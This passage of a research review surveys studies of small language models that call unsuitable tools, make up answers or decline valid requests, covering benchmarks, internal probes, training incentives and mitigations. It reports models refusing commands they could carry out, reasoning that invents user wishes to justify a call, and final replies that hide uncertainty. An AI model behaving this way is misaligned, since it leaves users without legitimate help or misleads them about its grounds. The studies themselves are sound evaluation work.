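The 2026 figures for BFCL's irrelevance category vary widely among models of about the same size. Verma found that Qwen3-8B correctly made no call in 91.5% of cases, Llama 3.1 8B in 79.0% and Mistral 7B in 46.0%. Each model had five runs of 40 items. If those 200 results are independent, the 95% confidence interval for Mistral 7B is about 39% to 53%, so sampling error can't explain why it scored so much lower than the others.

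Mistral 7B made unwanted calls about two and a half times as often as Llama 3.1 8B, and skill in making correct calls doesn't explain the difference. When a request did need a function, Mistral produced the expected call in 54.5% of cases and Llama in 55.5%, so comparing them on that score alone would hide the gap. As with any irrelevance score, the cases that passed because the model made no call may include some hallucinated direct answers.

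Choi, Lee and colleagues (*TOOLMATH*, 2026) found an even wider range across models. They turned the steps of worked mathematics solutions into small Python tools. In one condition, they removed the tools written for a problem and left only five distractor tools from the same branch of mathematics. Llama 3 8B still called a tool on 92.9% of problems and Qwen2.5 7B on 69.0%, compared with 15.2% for Claude 4.6 and 0.3% for GPT-5.

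The Llama model called a tool on 90.7% of problems when it had only the right tools, and removing them had little effect on that rate. Qwen2.5 7B called tools less often after the removal, down from 89.1%. Some calls in the distractor condition may have been reasonable, because a problem can be solved in more than one way. A direct answer can also be right in mathematics, and GPT-5 solved 99% of the problems while hardly using the tools. The test therefore measures how readily a model calls an unsuitable tool, and direct answers on it don't count as hallucinations.

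### Current small models in a home-automation system

Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, tested current small models inside a working home-automation system. The prompt listed every device in a real house or office, and the model had to turn a user's command into a list of device actions. The requested device existed in 77 cases and was missing in the other 39, where the correct output was an empty list. Many of those 39 commands named a device that existed only in the other building, or used a plausible name for an absent device.

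The prompt included a rule never to substitute another device, a warning that acting on the wrong one was far worse than doing nothing, and an example in which the user asks to turn off a television that isn't there. Gemma4 E2B still acted on 87.2% of the impossible requests, and Qwen3.5 2B on 66.7%.

Two other models made the opposite error. Qwen3.5 4B returned an empty list for 56 of the 77 commands it could have carried out. Its overall accuracy of 50.9% implies that it also declined all 39 impossible ones. Qwen3.5 0.8B returned an empty list for all 116 commands, so it was right on every impossible command and wrong on all the others. The model between these two in size, from the same family, acted too often.

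Somewhat larger models handled this task much better. Gemma4 E4B was right on 81.9% of the commands and Gemma4 12B on 95.7%. Kasnesis and colleagues caution that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the Gemma models were trained to run at reduced numerical precision and the Qwen models were not.

Across all the models, 53 of the 70 actions on impossible requests used a real device that the user had not asked for. This matches the earlier finding that models misuse distractor tools when the details fit. The required output format had no place for an ordinary reply, so the models could not give direct answers. A direct-answer rate of zero for such a system would therefore be a result of its output format.

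A larger model made a similar mistake in a test of the whole system. A user asked for the lights to come on whenever the living-room door opened, but the house had no door sensor. The version that sent every step to a hosted frontier model switched on every light in the house. The versions that handled the request with local models replied that there was no sensor.

### Size, family and test design

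Several of these tests include Qwen2.5 7B or an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so the tests can be compared with one another. The table shows how often each model called a tool when it should not have. For the two BFCL rows, the figure is 100% minus the published score.

| Source | Situation | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soni | The question needs no tool | 0.0% | 98.4% |
| Verma | No listed tool fits (BFCL version 4) | Not reported | 21.0% |
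| Ross and colleagues | No suitable tool (When2Call) | 35.0% | Not reported |
| Ross and colleagues | No listed tool fits (BFCL version 2) | 48.6% | 60.0% |
| Choi and colleagues | Only distractor tools remain | 69.0% | 92.9% |

Test design has a very large effect on the measured rate, which for Qwen2.5 7B ranges from 0% to 69% depending on the questions, the tools and the prompt. Even within BFCL's irrelevance category, the rate for Llama 3.1 8B is 60% in one study and 21% in the other. The two studies used different versions of the test, different samples of questions and probably different prompts, so it isn't possible to tell from the published figures how much each difference contributed to the gap.

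Differences between model families are more consistent. The Llama model called tools more often than the Qwen model in all three tests that covered both, and Llama 3.1 70B showed the same tendency on When2Call. Soni reached a similar conclusion from the control questions, where Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B differ by 89 percentage points in accuracy despite their similar size. A tester can therefore use a family's published results to help predict which failure to look for first. A Llama 3.1 model is likely to make unnecessary calls, while a Qwen 2.5 model is more likely to reply in text, where the tester has to distinguish made-up answers from pointless questions.

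The effect of size depends on the task. It was largest when Yang and colleagues tested whether models could judge if a request was complete, with an F1 of 5 for Llama 3.1 8B and 75 for Llama 3.1 70B. But in When2Call, the larger model still chose a tool call for 95% of the questions with a missing detail. The ability to detect a missing detail when prompted to look for it evidently doesn't ensure that a model will ask the user for it.

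Qwen2 7B caught about 6% of the missing details in ToolBench. Its successor, Qwen2.5 7B, chose a follow-up question in 60% of the When2Call cases with a missing detail and in only 15.5% of those where the request was complete. The newer model may simply be better, but When2Call's shorter requests and ready-made follow-up questions probably helped too. The low ToolBench scores therefore don't prove that a model of this size can't recognise a missing detail.

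There is little evidence that larger models give fewer hallucinated direct answers. Of these tests, only When2Call reports such answers separately from all other replies, and its larger Qwen model made up slightly more answers than the smaller one. The rate also depends on how a test defines a hallucinated answer, which probably explains much of why *The Reasoning Trap* reports higher rates for Qwen2.5 7B. A developer choosing a small model can use the published results to decide which failures to test for, but should measure the rate with the tools, prompt and software that the finished product will use.

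## Why small models answer directly

A model makes up an answer partly because of how it processes a request internally and partly because of how its developers trained it. In some experiments, researchers changed a model's internal activity or its training and saw its replies change, which is evidence of a cause. Other experiments found only correlations. Few of the experiments tested cases where a tool or detail was missing, so several explanations come from related problems, such as skipping a tool that is available.

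### A need for a tool that doesn't lead to a call

A model might skip a tool because nothing inside it registers the need, or because something does but has too little influence on the reply. Cheng and colleagues tried to tell these apart. Under their rule that a model needs a tool unless it answers correctly in all ten attempts without one, Llama 3.2 3B needed a calculator for 52% of the arithmetic problems, and Qwen3-8B for only 14%. They then offered each model the calculator:

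| Model | Problems that needed the calculator | No call when needed | Call when not needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,085 | 1,559 (75%) | 600 of 1,915 (31%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,623 | 1,204 (74%) | 335 of 2,377 (14%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 834 | 581 (70%) | 481 of 3,166 (15%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 578 | 140 (24%) | 1,526 of 3,422 (45%) |

A suitable tool was always available, so in these cases the models skipped calls rather than lacked a tool. Llama 3.2 3B called the calculator on 25% of the problems that needed it and 31% of those that didn't, which is slightly worse than calling at random. Qwen3-8B skipped far fewer needed calls, but it used the calculator on nearly half the problems it could solve alone.

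The next step was to look for a sign of the need inside the models. For each token, every layer of a model produces a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers. Cheng and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

P(tool needed) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the hidden state, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the total to a probability. A second probe of the same form was trained to predict whether the model would call the tool.

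On new arithmetic problems, the first probe predicted the need for a tool moderately well from the middle and late layers of most of the models. It did worse on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 factual questions for which the models could use a search tool. The second probe predicted tool calls well on both.

The weights of each probe define a direction. Moving a hidden state along the first direction raises the predicted need, and moving it along the second raises the predicted chance of a call. If the need drove the calls, the two directions should be similar. They were partly aligned in some middle layers of the Qwen models, but their cosine similarity was close to 0 in the late layers at the last prompt token, where the model chooses its first word of output.

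Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models often detect the need for a tool but fail to act on it, which they call a "knowing-doing gap". In most of the mismatches they traced, the first probe correctly predicted whether a tool was needed, but the model did the opposite. This happened even when the probe's prediction was close to 0 or 1, so uncertainty doesn't explain the mismatches.

The probes seem to have found a real signal in at least one model. In a further experiment, the researchers forced two models to call a tool exactly when the first probe predicted a need, so any remaining mismatches were the probe's errors. On new arithmetic problems, the probe was wrong 14.8% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B, while never calling a tool would have been wrong about 41% of the time. The evidence for Qwen3-8B is weaker, because the probe's error rate was 9.4% and never calling would have been wrong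 only about 14% of the time.

It is less clear that the signal shows that the model knows its own limits. A probe could predict the need for a tool from the length of an arithmetic expression, since longer ones are harder. Cheng and colleagues point out that factual questions give few such clues, which may be why the probes did worse on them. The right angle between the directions also partly reflects the behaviour in the table. Needing a tool and calling one are barely related there, so the directions that predict them could hardly be the same.

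The causal evidence covers only the second direction. Cheng and colleagues pushed the hidden states along it on arithmetic problems where the models had skipped a needed call, and both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B then made the call every time. On TruthfulQA, the same push produced a call in 98.4% of cases for Llama and 66.2% for Qwen. They didn't push along the need direction, because no output shows directly what a model recognises. Pushing along it and counting the calls would still have tested whether the need signal affects the decision.

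The models' own statements about whether they needed a tool were also unreliable. When Cheng and colleagues first asked whether a tool was necessary, Llama 3.1 8B answered no for all 817 factual questions, although it needed the search tool for 228 of them. On 49% of the arithmetic problems, asking first changed whether Qwen3-8B called the calculator. *To Call or Not to Call* reports a similar pattern in six open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. Classifiers trained on the models' hidden states generally predicted the need for a tool better than the models' own statements did.

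When the tool is missing, the signal that a tool is needed would have to lead to an abstention instead of a call. These experiments didn't test whether it does. But if the signal has little influence even when the right tool is listed, it would be optimistic to expect it to produce an abstention when the tool is missing.

### Deciding before reasoning

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) present evidence that a reasoning model is often already leaning towards a decision about whether to call a tool before it writes out the reasoning that should give it a chance to notice a tool is missing. They trained linear probes on the hidden states of Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B just before the first word of reasoning, using questions from When2Call and BFCL. Given one case where the model went on to call a tool and one where it didn't, the probes identified which was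 which more than 90% of the time for both models on both tests.

The decision may still change during the reasoning. The early predictions matched those made at the end of the reasoning only a little over 80% of the time. In the remaining cases, either the reasoning changed the outcome or the early prediction was wrong.

To test whether hidden states affect the decision to call a tool, Esakkiraja and colleagues took a model's average hidden state before a tool call and subtracted its average before a reply with no call. They added this difference to the model's hidden states to encourage calls, or subtracted it to discourage them. On When2Call, the largest addition changed Qwen3-4B's decision in 62 of 100 cases, and the largest subtraction changed it in 49. GLM-Z1-9B's decision changed less often, in 21 and 11 cases. Adding a vector of similar size in an unrelated direction changed no decisions.

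In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally replied that it couldn't play songs. When it was pushed towards calling the tool, its reasoning still included the fact that the tool only changed the volume, but ended with the conclusion that it should set the volume to 100. Two LLM judges agreed on how to classify 58 of Qwen's 62 changed decisions, and in 53 of those the new reasoning contained invented facts, default values or user wishes to justify the call. Developers therefore can't assume that a model's written reasoning shows why it acted.

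The push continued while the model was reasoning, so the experiment shows that the direction influences the decision, but not that it does so only before the reasoning. The researchers also grouped direct answers, follow-up questions and abstentions together as "no call", so their results concern when a model decides to call a tool and can't show when it decides to make something up.

Esakkiraja and colleagues also misreport the mix of correct responses in When2Call. They give about 57% tool calls, 12% direct answers, 14% follow-up questions and 17% abstentions, while Ross and colleagues report 35%, 0%, 29% and 35%. The error shouldn't affect the probes, which were trained on what each model did and not on the answer key.

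### Training data with few refusals

Developers teach a model to use tools by training it on example conversations. If almost every example with a list of tools ends in a successful call, the model has little chance to learn when to decline. Ross and colleagues think this is probably why so few models abstained on When2Call. Of the public data sets they considered, only Glaive v2 includes requests with a missing tool or detail, and it doesn't separate them from the other examples. Hermes and APIGen, two other popular sets, don't cover these cases.

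This explanation is an inference from public data, because Ross and colleagues didn't examine the training data for Llama or Qwen. They do know the data for their own Minitron 8B, which included APIGen and Glaive v2. Minitron abstained on more of the missing-tool questions than Qwen 2.5 7B or Llama 3.1 70B did. That fits the explanation, since its training data included at least some examples of declining, but the models differ in many other ways. Retraining on more such examples does make a model abstain more often, but this doesn't prove that a shortage of them caused the direct answers.

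Another set of models with public training data offers similar evidence. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 data sets. None involves tools, but some resemble missing-detail cases. In one, the user gives a dog's prescribed dose per kilogram and asks how much medicine to give, without mentioning the dog's weight.

The researchers used these questions to test Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a version after each stage of training. The first stage after the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, was supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example replies. The fine-tuned model abstained more often than the base model in most categories, but much less often when the question lacked necessary context, as in the example of the dog. Fine-tuning clearly caused this drop, because the researchers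 compared the same model before and after that one stage. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data may contain too few questions of this kind, but they didn't add more and repeat the training, so this explanation is still a guess.

A shortage of refusals in the training data can explain why a model seldom abstains, but not what it does instead. If the training examples with tools usually end in a call, the model will tend to call whatever tool is listed. A prompt that lists no tools looks like an ordinary conversation, and most training examples of ordinary conversations end in an answer. Other parts of the training must also matter. Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 70B both seldom abstained on the same questions, but Qwen mostly asked pointless follow-up questions, while Llama mostly called the wrong tool.

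### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests encourage models to guess. A typical test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one or an abstention. A guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, so guessing scores better on average than abstaining unless the guess is certain to be wrong.

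If a wrong answer instead costs *c* points, the expected score becomes:

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)

If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *c* points, a guess has an expected score above 0 only when its probability of being right, *p*, is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of 1 point, a guess needs a better than 50% chance of being right, and with a penalty of 3 it needs better than 75%. To discourage any answer with less than a 90% chance, the penalty has to be 9.

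Suppose the weather assistant has no way of looking anything up. It might guess an exact pollen count, with perhaps a 2% chance of being right. It might also guess that Lisbon will be dry on 14 March, which would be right two times in three if it rains there on one March day in three. The expected scores are:

| Reply | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "About 40 grains per cubic metre" | 0.02 | −0.96 | −2.92 |
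| "It will stay dry" | 0.67 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Abstention | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even a small penalty for wrong answers makes guessing the pollen count worse than abstaining, but guessing on a yes-or-no question can still be the better choice under a moderate penalty. Under the Lisbon assumption, abstaining about the rain is better only if the penalty exceeds 2. BFCL's irrelevance category is worse than having no penalty, because an invented pollen count passes every time.

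Scoring has a more direct effect when developers use it to train the model. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *The Reasoning Trap* describes a common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which generates several answers to the same question and compares each answer's score with their average.

Suppose a model replies to a question eight times, giving two right answers, five wrong ones and one abstention. If right answers score 1 and all other replies score 0, the average is 0.25. Training makes the right answers more likely because they score above average, and it discourages the abstention as much as each wrong answer. If all eight replies score 0, none is above average, so the abstention still gains nothing. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, the average in the first case falls to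 −0.375. The abstention's score of 0 is then above average, so training makes it more likely.

Two experiments show that rewarding models for right answers to answerable questions can make them worse at declining. *The Reasoning Trap* used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics problems that involved no tools. As the model's mathematics improved, it hallucinated more on both SimpleToolHalluBench tasks. Kirichenko and colleagues found that Tülu 3's abstention rate fell during a later stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program could check. Their results for the 70-billion-parameter version were consistent with this.

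Both comparisons are causal, because they show the same model before and after a change in training, but they don't isolate the effect of the scoring rule. The questions in these stages had answers, so a model might have learned to treat every question as answerable, regardless of how wrong answers were scored. Repeating the training on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, with and without a penalty for wrong answers, would separate the two explanations.

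### Training models to reason

*The Reasoning Trap* also tested whether reasoning itself makes tool hallucination worse. It trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on the same synthetic tool tasks, with the same reward and settings. One version called tools directly, while the other had to write out its reasoning first. The table shows their hallucination rates on SimpleToolHalluBench and their scores on the training tasks' validation set:

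| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | No tools listed | Distractor tool listed | Tool-task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to think, then act | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

These rates also count invented tool calls, so the number of made-up answers alone could have changed by more or less than the table suggests. A general loss of ability doesn't explain the rise, because after the think-then-act training the model's score on an instruction-following test fell only from 62.4 to 59.8, and its score on BFCL's longer conversations rose from 13.6 to 23.5.

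The experiment is good evidence that this kind of training increases hallucination, but the role of the reasoning step is less certain. The version that reasoned also learned the tool tasks far better. Every task came with the tools to solve it, so a model that learned the tasks well may also have learned that a suitable tool always exists. Comparing the two versions at points in training with equal task scores would show whether reasoning adds anything beyond that.

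A simpler test is to switch reasoning on and off in a model that has already learned both modes. In Qwen3-8B, switching it on raised the hallucination rate from 4.1% to 5.4% when no tools were listed, a difference of about four questions in 296 that could easily be chance. With a distractor tool, the rate rose from 36.2% to 56.8%. Some of that rise may come from the prompt, because in the distractor task only the system message for reasoning models included an instruction to think and then call functions.

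Liu, Lin and colleagues found the opposite for Qwen3-8B, which made fewer wrong calls when it could reason. They counted only tool calls, while *The Reasoning Trap* also counts made-up answers. A model that reasons might call fewer unsuitable tools but make up more answers. That would fit both results, but neither study reports the counts needed to confirm it.

The gap between ordinary models and their separately trained reasoning versions also varies. With no tools listed, the rate was 3.4% for the ordinary 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 29.4% for its reasoning version. For the 235-billion-parameter pair, the rates were 3.7% and 6.1%.

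Measurements inside the models show only correlations and don't yet explain the increase. After the mathematics training, Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states had changed more for tool requests than for mathematics problems. This might suggest damage specific to tool use, though in the model trained on tool tasks, the hidden states changed by similar amounts for both. A linear classifier applied to the model's late layers distinguished correct from hallucinated responses with an accuracy of a little over 64%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

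Kirichenko and colleagues compared two larger reasoning models, of 32 and 70 billion parameters, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less often on average. Giving the 32-billion-parameter model more room to reason improved its accuracy on answerable mathematics and science questions, but its abstention rate on unanswerable ones stayed the same or fell. Uncertainty often appeared in the reasoning, but the final reply still gave a definite answer, so a user who saw only that reply would not know about the doubt.

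Reasoning can also prevent guesses. Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, used Qwen3-8B to plan tasks and delegate them to other small models that could search the web, run code or read files. Switching on reasoning in the planning model raised accuracy on GAIA, a test of tasks that need tools, from 12.7% to 23.0%. Without reasoning, the planner sometimes used its first plausible guess without checking it. In one case it kept calling a nonexistent video-analysis tool until it ran out of turns. With reasoning, it identified the tool as missing and found another way to get the information.

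The accuracy gain from reasoning was measured, but the account of premature guessing comes from selected examples, so there is no rate to compare with the other studies. Żywot and colleagues also found that reasoning sometimes did harm. In some cases the planner produced an answer in its reasoning without making the call that would have checked it, and in others it treated a source as inaccessible without trying it.

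The conflicting results probably reflect differences in the tasks. Most GAIA tasks have an answer that the available tools can help to find, so a model that works harder does better. In SimpleToolHalluBench and *AbstentionBench*'s unanswerable questions, the same persistence can lead the model to make up what is missing. A developer deciding whether to turn on reasoning should therefore test it on both kinds of request.

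### Familiar names

A model may also answer because it recognizes a name, even when it doesn't know the fact the user wants. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a mechanism of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of internal features leads the model to decline questions by default. When the model reads a name it knows, other features suppress that group and allow the model to answer.

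The mechanism works well when the model has learned the relevant fact, but it can fail when the model has learned a name and little else. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of one he hadn't written. To test for a cause, the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name unfamiliar to the model. The model normally declined to answer, but it made up a sport when they artificially activated the features for a known answer.

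In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found related signals in a small model, Gemma 2 2B, and in its 9-billion-parameter version. These signals are directions in the hidden states that reflect whether the model knows a particular athlete, film, city or song. Pushing the hidden states along the direction for unknown names made the model refuse questions about famous ones, and pushing them along the direction for known names made it invent facts about people and things it didn't know.

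Both studies intervened in the models, so their evidence is causal, but neither involved tools. If the same mechanism operates in tool use, a model asked for today's pollen count in Lisbon could make one up, because the familiar name suppresses its tendency to decline even though it has no way of knowing the count. A tester could check this by asking for the count in Lisbon and in an invented town. If the model makes up a value only for Lisbon, the name is probably influencing its reply. The model might also decline for the invented town because no such town exists, so a real but obscure village would be a useful third case.

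The wording of a request may also matter, judging by two replies that Żywot and colleagues collected from Qwen3-8B without tools. When asked for the castle in the city where the performer of *Never Too Loud* was formed, the model replied "Tower of London". The correct answer is Casa Loma, since the band, Danko Jones, comes from Toronto. When asked about an attached spreadsheet that it couldn't open, the model said that it couldn't answer without the data. Only the spreadsheet request mentions the missing information, which may be why the model declined it. Two examples are too few to establish this, but it would be worth including both kinds of request in a test.

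### Which causes are specific to small models

The clearest disadvantage of a small model is that it needs tools more often. The two Llama models tested by Cheng and colleagues skipped needed calls at almost the same rate, but Llama 3.2 3B needed the calculator for more of the arithmetic problems. It therefore gave unreliable direct answers to 39% of all the problems, compared with 30% for Llama 3.1 8B.

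Small models may also be worse at matching their calls to their needs. One measure is the share of questions on which a model called the tool when it needed it, minus the share on which it called the tool when it didn't. A higher figure is better, and a negative one means that the model called the tool more often when it didn't need it. The published counts of Cheng and colleagues give these differences in percentage points:

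| Model | Arithmetic | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −6 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 22 |
| Qwen3-4B | 15 | 7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31 | 14 |

The larger model did better in both families and on both sets of questions, although chance could explain the gap between the Qwen models on TruthfulQA. The pattern is promising but not established, because there are only two pairs of models and the Llama models come from different releases. Cheng and colleagues found the same near-right angle between the need and call directions in Llama 3.1 70B, so the angle can't explain why the smaller models did worse.

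Reasoning training might also have a greater effect in small models, since the gap between the ordinary and reasoning versions of Qwen3 was 26 points at 4 billion parameters and about 2 points at 235 billion. But in another small Qwen3 model, with 8 billion parameters, switching reasoning on made almost no difference when no tools were listed. The much larger DeepSeek and Kimi models also hallucinated more in their reasoning versions, by about 7 and 3 points. The problem isn't confined to small models, even if some of them have it more severely.

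Training data and scoring affect models of every size. Kirichenko and colleagues found almost no difference in average abstention between Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The incentive to guess may still matter more for a small model, because it knows fewer facts and so faces more questions where it should abstain. Scoring that doesn't penalize wrong answers trains it to guess at all of them.

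Size is also a poor guide to how readily a model calls a tool. When *To Call or Not to Call* offered models web search for 500 questions about people, places and other named subjects, Llama 3.2 3B searched every time. Mistral Small 3.1, with 24 billion parameters, never searched, although its average score would have risen from 0.70 to 0.83 if it always had. Given different questions and a different prompt, the same Llama model left the calculator unused on three-quarters of the problems that needed it.

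## Reducing direct answers and what it costs

A developer can change the prompt, add software around the model, or retrain it. Most of these remedies make the model decline or ask more often, so they can also stop it from completing requests that its tools could handle. A developer should rerun the control requests along with the test questions after each change to check for this. Of the experiments with tools described here, only those using When2Call count hallucinated direct answers separately. The others measure related errors, so their gains only roughly indicate how much a remedy reduces hallucinated direct answers.

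### Instructions and examples in the prompt

*The Reasoning Trap* tested adding one sentence to the system message for its version of Qwen2.5-7B that had learned to reason before calling tools: "You must not use any tools that are not explicitly provided to you." With no tools listed, the hallucination rate fell from 90.2% to 87.5%, a difference of about eight questions in 296. With a distractor tool, it fell from 100% to 98.9%. The model's score on tool tasks barely changed (0.45 to 0.44).

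This sentence forbids unlisted tools but not made-up answers. A model that invents a restaurant's address without mentioning a tool has obeyed it, yet the judge counts the reply as a hallucination. A better instruction would cover both, such as "If no listed tool can supply the information, say so and do not estimate it."

Even so, small models often fail to follow such instructions. Ross and colleagues instructed Llama 3.1 8B to use a tool only if it directly answered the question, but the model still chose a tool call on 67% of questions that listed no tools. Gemma4 E2B also failed to follow explicit instructions in the home-automation test. Larger models may respond better, as GPT-4o did when it was prompted to abstain without evidence.

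Worked examples lengthen the prompt and have mixed effects. Yang and colleagues added four to their yes-or-no test, two with everything the tools needed and two with something missing. On ToolBench requests with a swapped tool, Llama 3.1 8B's F1 rose from 56 to 70. On requests with a missing detail, its F1 rose only from 5 to 15, while Claude 3 Haiku's fell from 28 to 1. A developer should test the examples on the model that will use them.

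### A step-by-step check before replying

Yang and colleagues got larger gains from a prompt they call Structured Verification. It takes the model through five steps:

1. Summarise what the user wants.
2. Identify the data or functions needed to provide it.
3. Check whether the listed tools offer them.
4. Check whether the user has given enough information for a valid call. If a necessary value is missing, the request can't go ahead.
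5. Answer "Yes" if a tool can serve the request, and otherwise "No".

For "Will it rain on 14 March?", the first three steps lead to `get_weather`, and the fourth should reveal that the user hasn't named a city.

The table shows estimates, based on the published scores, of how many incomplete requests each model caught and how many complete ones it wrongly rejected. The estimates are for ToolBench requests with a missing detail and assume equal numbers of altered and unaltered requests.

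| Model | Caught, plain prompt | Caught, five steps | Wrongly rejected, plain prompt | Wrongly rejected, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-small | 0% | 65% | 0% | 24% |
| Qwen2 7B | 6% | 43% | 4% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3% | 70% | 2% | 46% |
| GPT-4o mini | 23% | 91% | 8% | 40% |

All four models detected far more of the missing details, but they also rejected many requests they should have accepted. Llama 3.1 8B's F1 rose from 5 to 65, still below the 67 for always answering "No", and its accuracy rose from 50% to 62%. On the shorter API-Bank requests, the same model reached 76%, close to the 81% that people achieved.

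The prompt is less useful when the tool is missing. On ToolBench requests with a swapped tool, it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 69% to 68% and GPT-4o's from 76% to 71%. Asking the Llama model to begin with brief reasoning raised its accuracy to 75%. For Phi-3-small and Qwen2 7B, the five steps worked better than brief reasoning, so both are worth trying.

These experiments scored judgments, and an application still has to turn a "No" into a suitable reply. In a separate test with the plain prompt, Yang and colleagues asked models to explain their correct "No" answers. GPT-4 judged 87% of Mistral 7B's explanations correct when a tool was missing, but only 9 of 19 when a detail was missing. The usual mistake was claiming that no suitable tool existed. A user who asked about the weather but forgot to name a city would be told that the assistant can't check the weather, when it only needed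 to ask for the city.

One way to prevent this is to have the model output the name of the missing parameter at step 4, then have the software check it against the tool specification. If the parameter is required, the application prompts the user for it. The five steps also slow every reply, because the model has to write several sentences first. This delay matters on a phone, so a developer should record it along with the two error rates.

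### Asking the question twice

The Second Guess method of Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal needs no training and no access to the model's internals. The software gives the model a multiple-choice question, then repeats it with "I don't know" added to the options. It keeps the answer if the model picks the same one both times, and records an abstention if the answer changes in any way.

The tests covered four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using 100 questions from each of four collections. On average, the method cut wrong answers from 40.3% of all questions to 20.1%. It also discarded right answers to 9.3% of the questions, or roughly one right answer for every two wrong ones removed. The gain was largest where a model's initial accuracy was lowest. Qwen3-4B showed no gain on one set of common-sense questions, where it already got about 85% right.

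Offering the extra option once, without comparing answers, reduced errors only to 38.0%. The models rarely chose "I don't know", even when they were wrong. On one hard collection, the Qwen model changed 21 wrong answers to another option and only two to "I don't know". The method therefore works mainly by detecting unstable guesses.

None of these questions involved tools. A developer could adapt the idea by asking for the pollen count twice and withholding the answer if the model gives 40 the first time and 65 the second. But a model can also guess "moderate" both times, and that guess would reach the user. The method is better suited to obscure facts, which a small model may have stored, than to live readings, which it can't have stored. It also roughly doubles the computing time per question.

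### Checking for a missing fact outside the model

Software can also check whether an answer has any support before the user sees it. *Why Didn't It Check?* tested such a check in August 2026 on Qwen3-32B, which is well above the usual size limit for a small model. Each task showed a table of five candidates and asked for the only one that qualified, if there was one. One field was marked as not supplied, and the model could make one call to look it up. The prompt stated that a missing value was unknown, not false.

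Suppose Ana meets every condition, and Ben meets every condition but one, for which his value is missing. If the value is "no", only Ana qualifies. If it is "yes", both qualify, and the correct reply is that the conditions don't identify a single candidate. The answer depends on the missing value, so a model that names Ana without looking it up has made an unsupported claim, even if Ana turns out to be right.

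The rule follows the same logic:

1. Wait for the model's final answer.
2. If the answer names a candidate, try every permitted value for the missing field.
3. If different values lead to different correct answers, label the claim unsupported.
4. Look up the missing value, give it to the model, and let the model answer again.

The rule never needs to know the correct answer or how confident the model is.

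In the largest experiment, Qwen answered 256 prompts twice each, with different random seeds. It looked up the missing value in 469 of the 512 responses and made an unsupported claim in 33 (6.4%). Those 33 came from 31 prompts, 29 of which produced the error under only one seed. A tester who runs each prompt once could easily miss failures like these.

To test what makes the model correct itself, the experiment continued each of the 33 conversations from just after the claim in three ways. The lookup returned evidence against the claim, evidence for it, or a message containing no value. The three messages had the same format and length and differed by a single character, a code whose meaning varied between prompts. Qwen withdrew all 33 claims when the evidence contradicted them and kept all 33 when the evidence supported them or the message contained no value.

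The last result matters when a tool is missing, because a lookup then has nothing to return. If Qwen is typical, sending the model an empty result won't make it withdraw a made-up answer. The software would have to block the answer and show the user an abstention instead.

A separate experiment tested the rule on 64 tasks in which the answer depended on a missing value. Qwen looked up the value unprompted in 41 tasks, declined to name a candidate in two, and made an unsupported claim in 21. The rule forced a lookup in those 21 tasks, which corrected 10 wrong claims and confirmed 11 that had been right by luck. Correct answers rose from 54 to 64, and the rule added 21 lookups and 21 replies.

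It is less clear how often the rule would interrupt the model needlessly. The experiment included 32 control tasks with complete information, and the software deliberately forced a redundant lookup in 30 of them. All the answers stayed correct, which shows only that the extra evidence did no harm. The rule is also unnecessary for some models. Gemma 4 31B looked up the value in all 512 of its first responses to the same tasks, although it used sampling settings chosen for Qwen.

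The hardest part of using the rule elsewhere is finding the missing fact. In the tables it was explicitly marked and had only a few possible values, which isn't the case in an ordinary request. Missing details are easier to detect than missing tools, because the software can compare a tool's required parameters with the values in the conversation. To detect a missing tool, it needs some way to recognise that a question depends on live or private information.

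### Deciding separately whether any tool applies

A small classifier can make that decision before the language model writes anything. *Selection Is Retrieval, Abstention Is Not* (Lee, 2026) tested this approach for an assistant with 70 on-device actions. Lee wrote 600 requests in Korean and English. Of these, 150 needed something the device couldn't do and should have gone to a server.

The simplest router in the test ranks the actions by how many short character sequences their descriptions share with the request. This takes 0.14 milliseconds and a 17-kilobyte index. But the router always returns the closest action, even when none is suitable, and it sent 134 of the 150 impossible requests to a local action. When Lee added a separate check on whether any action applied, that number fell to 12.

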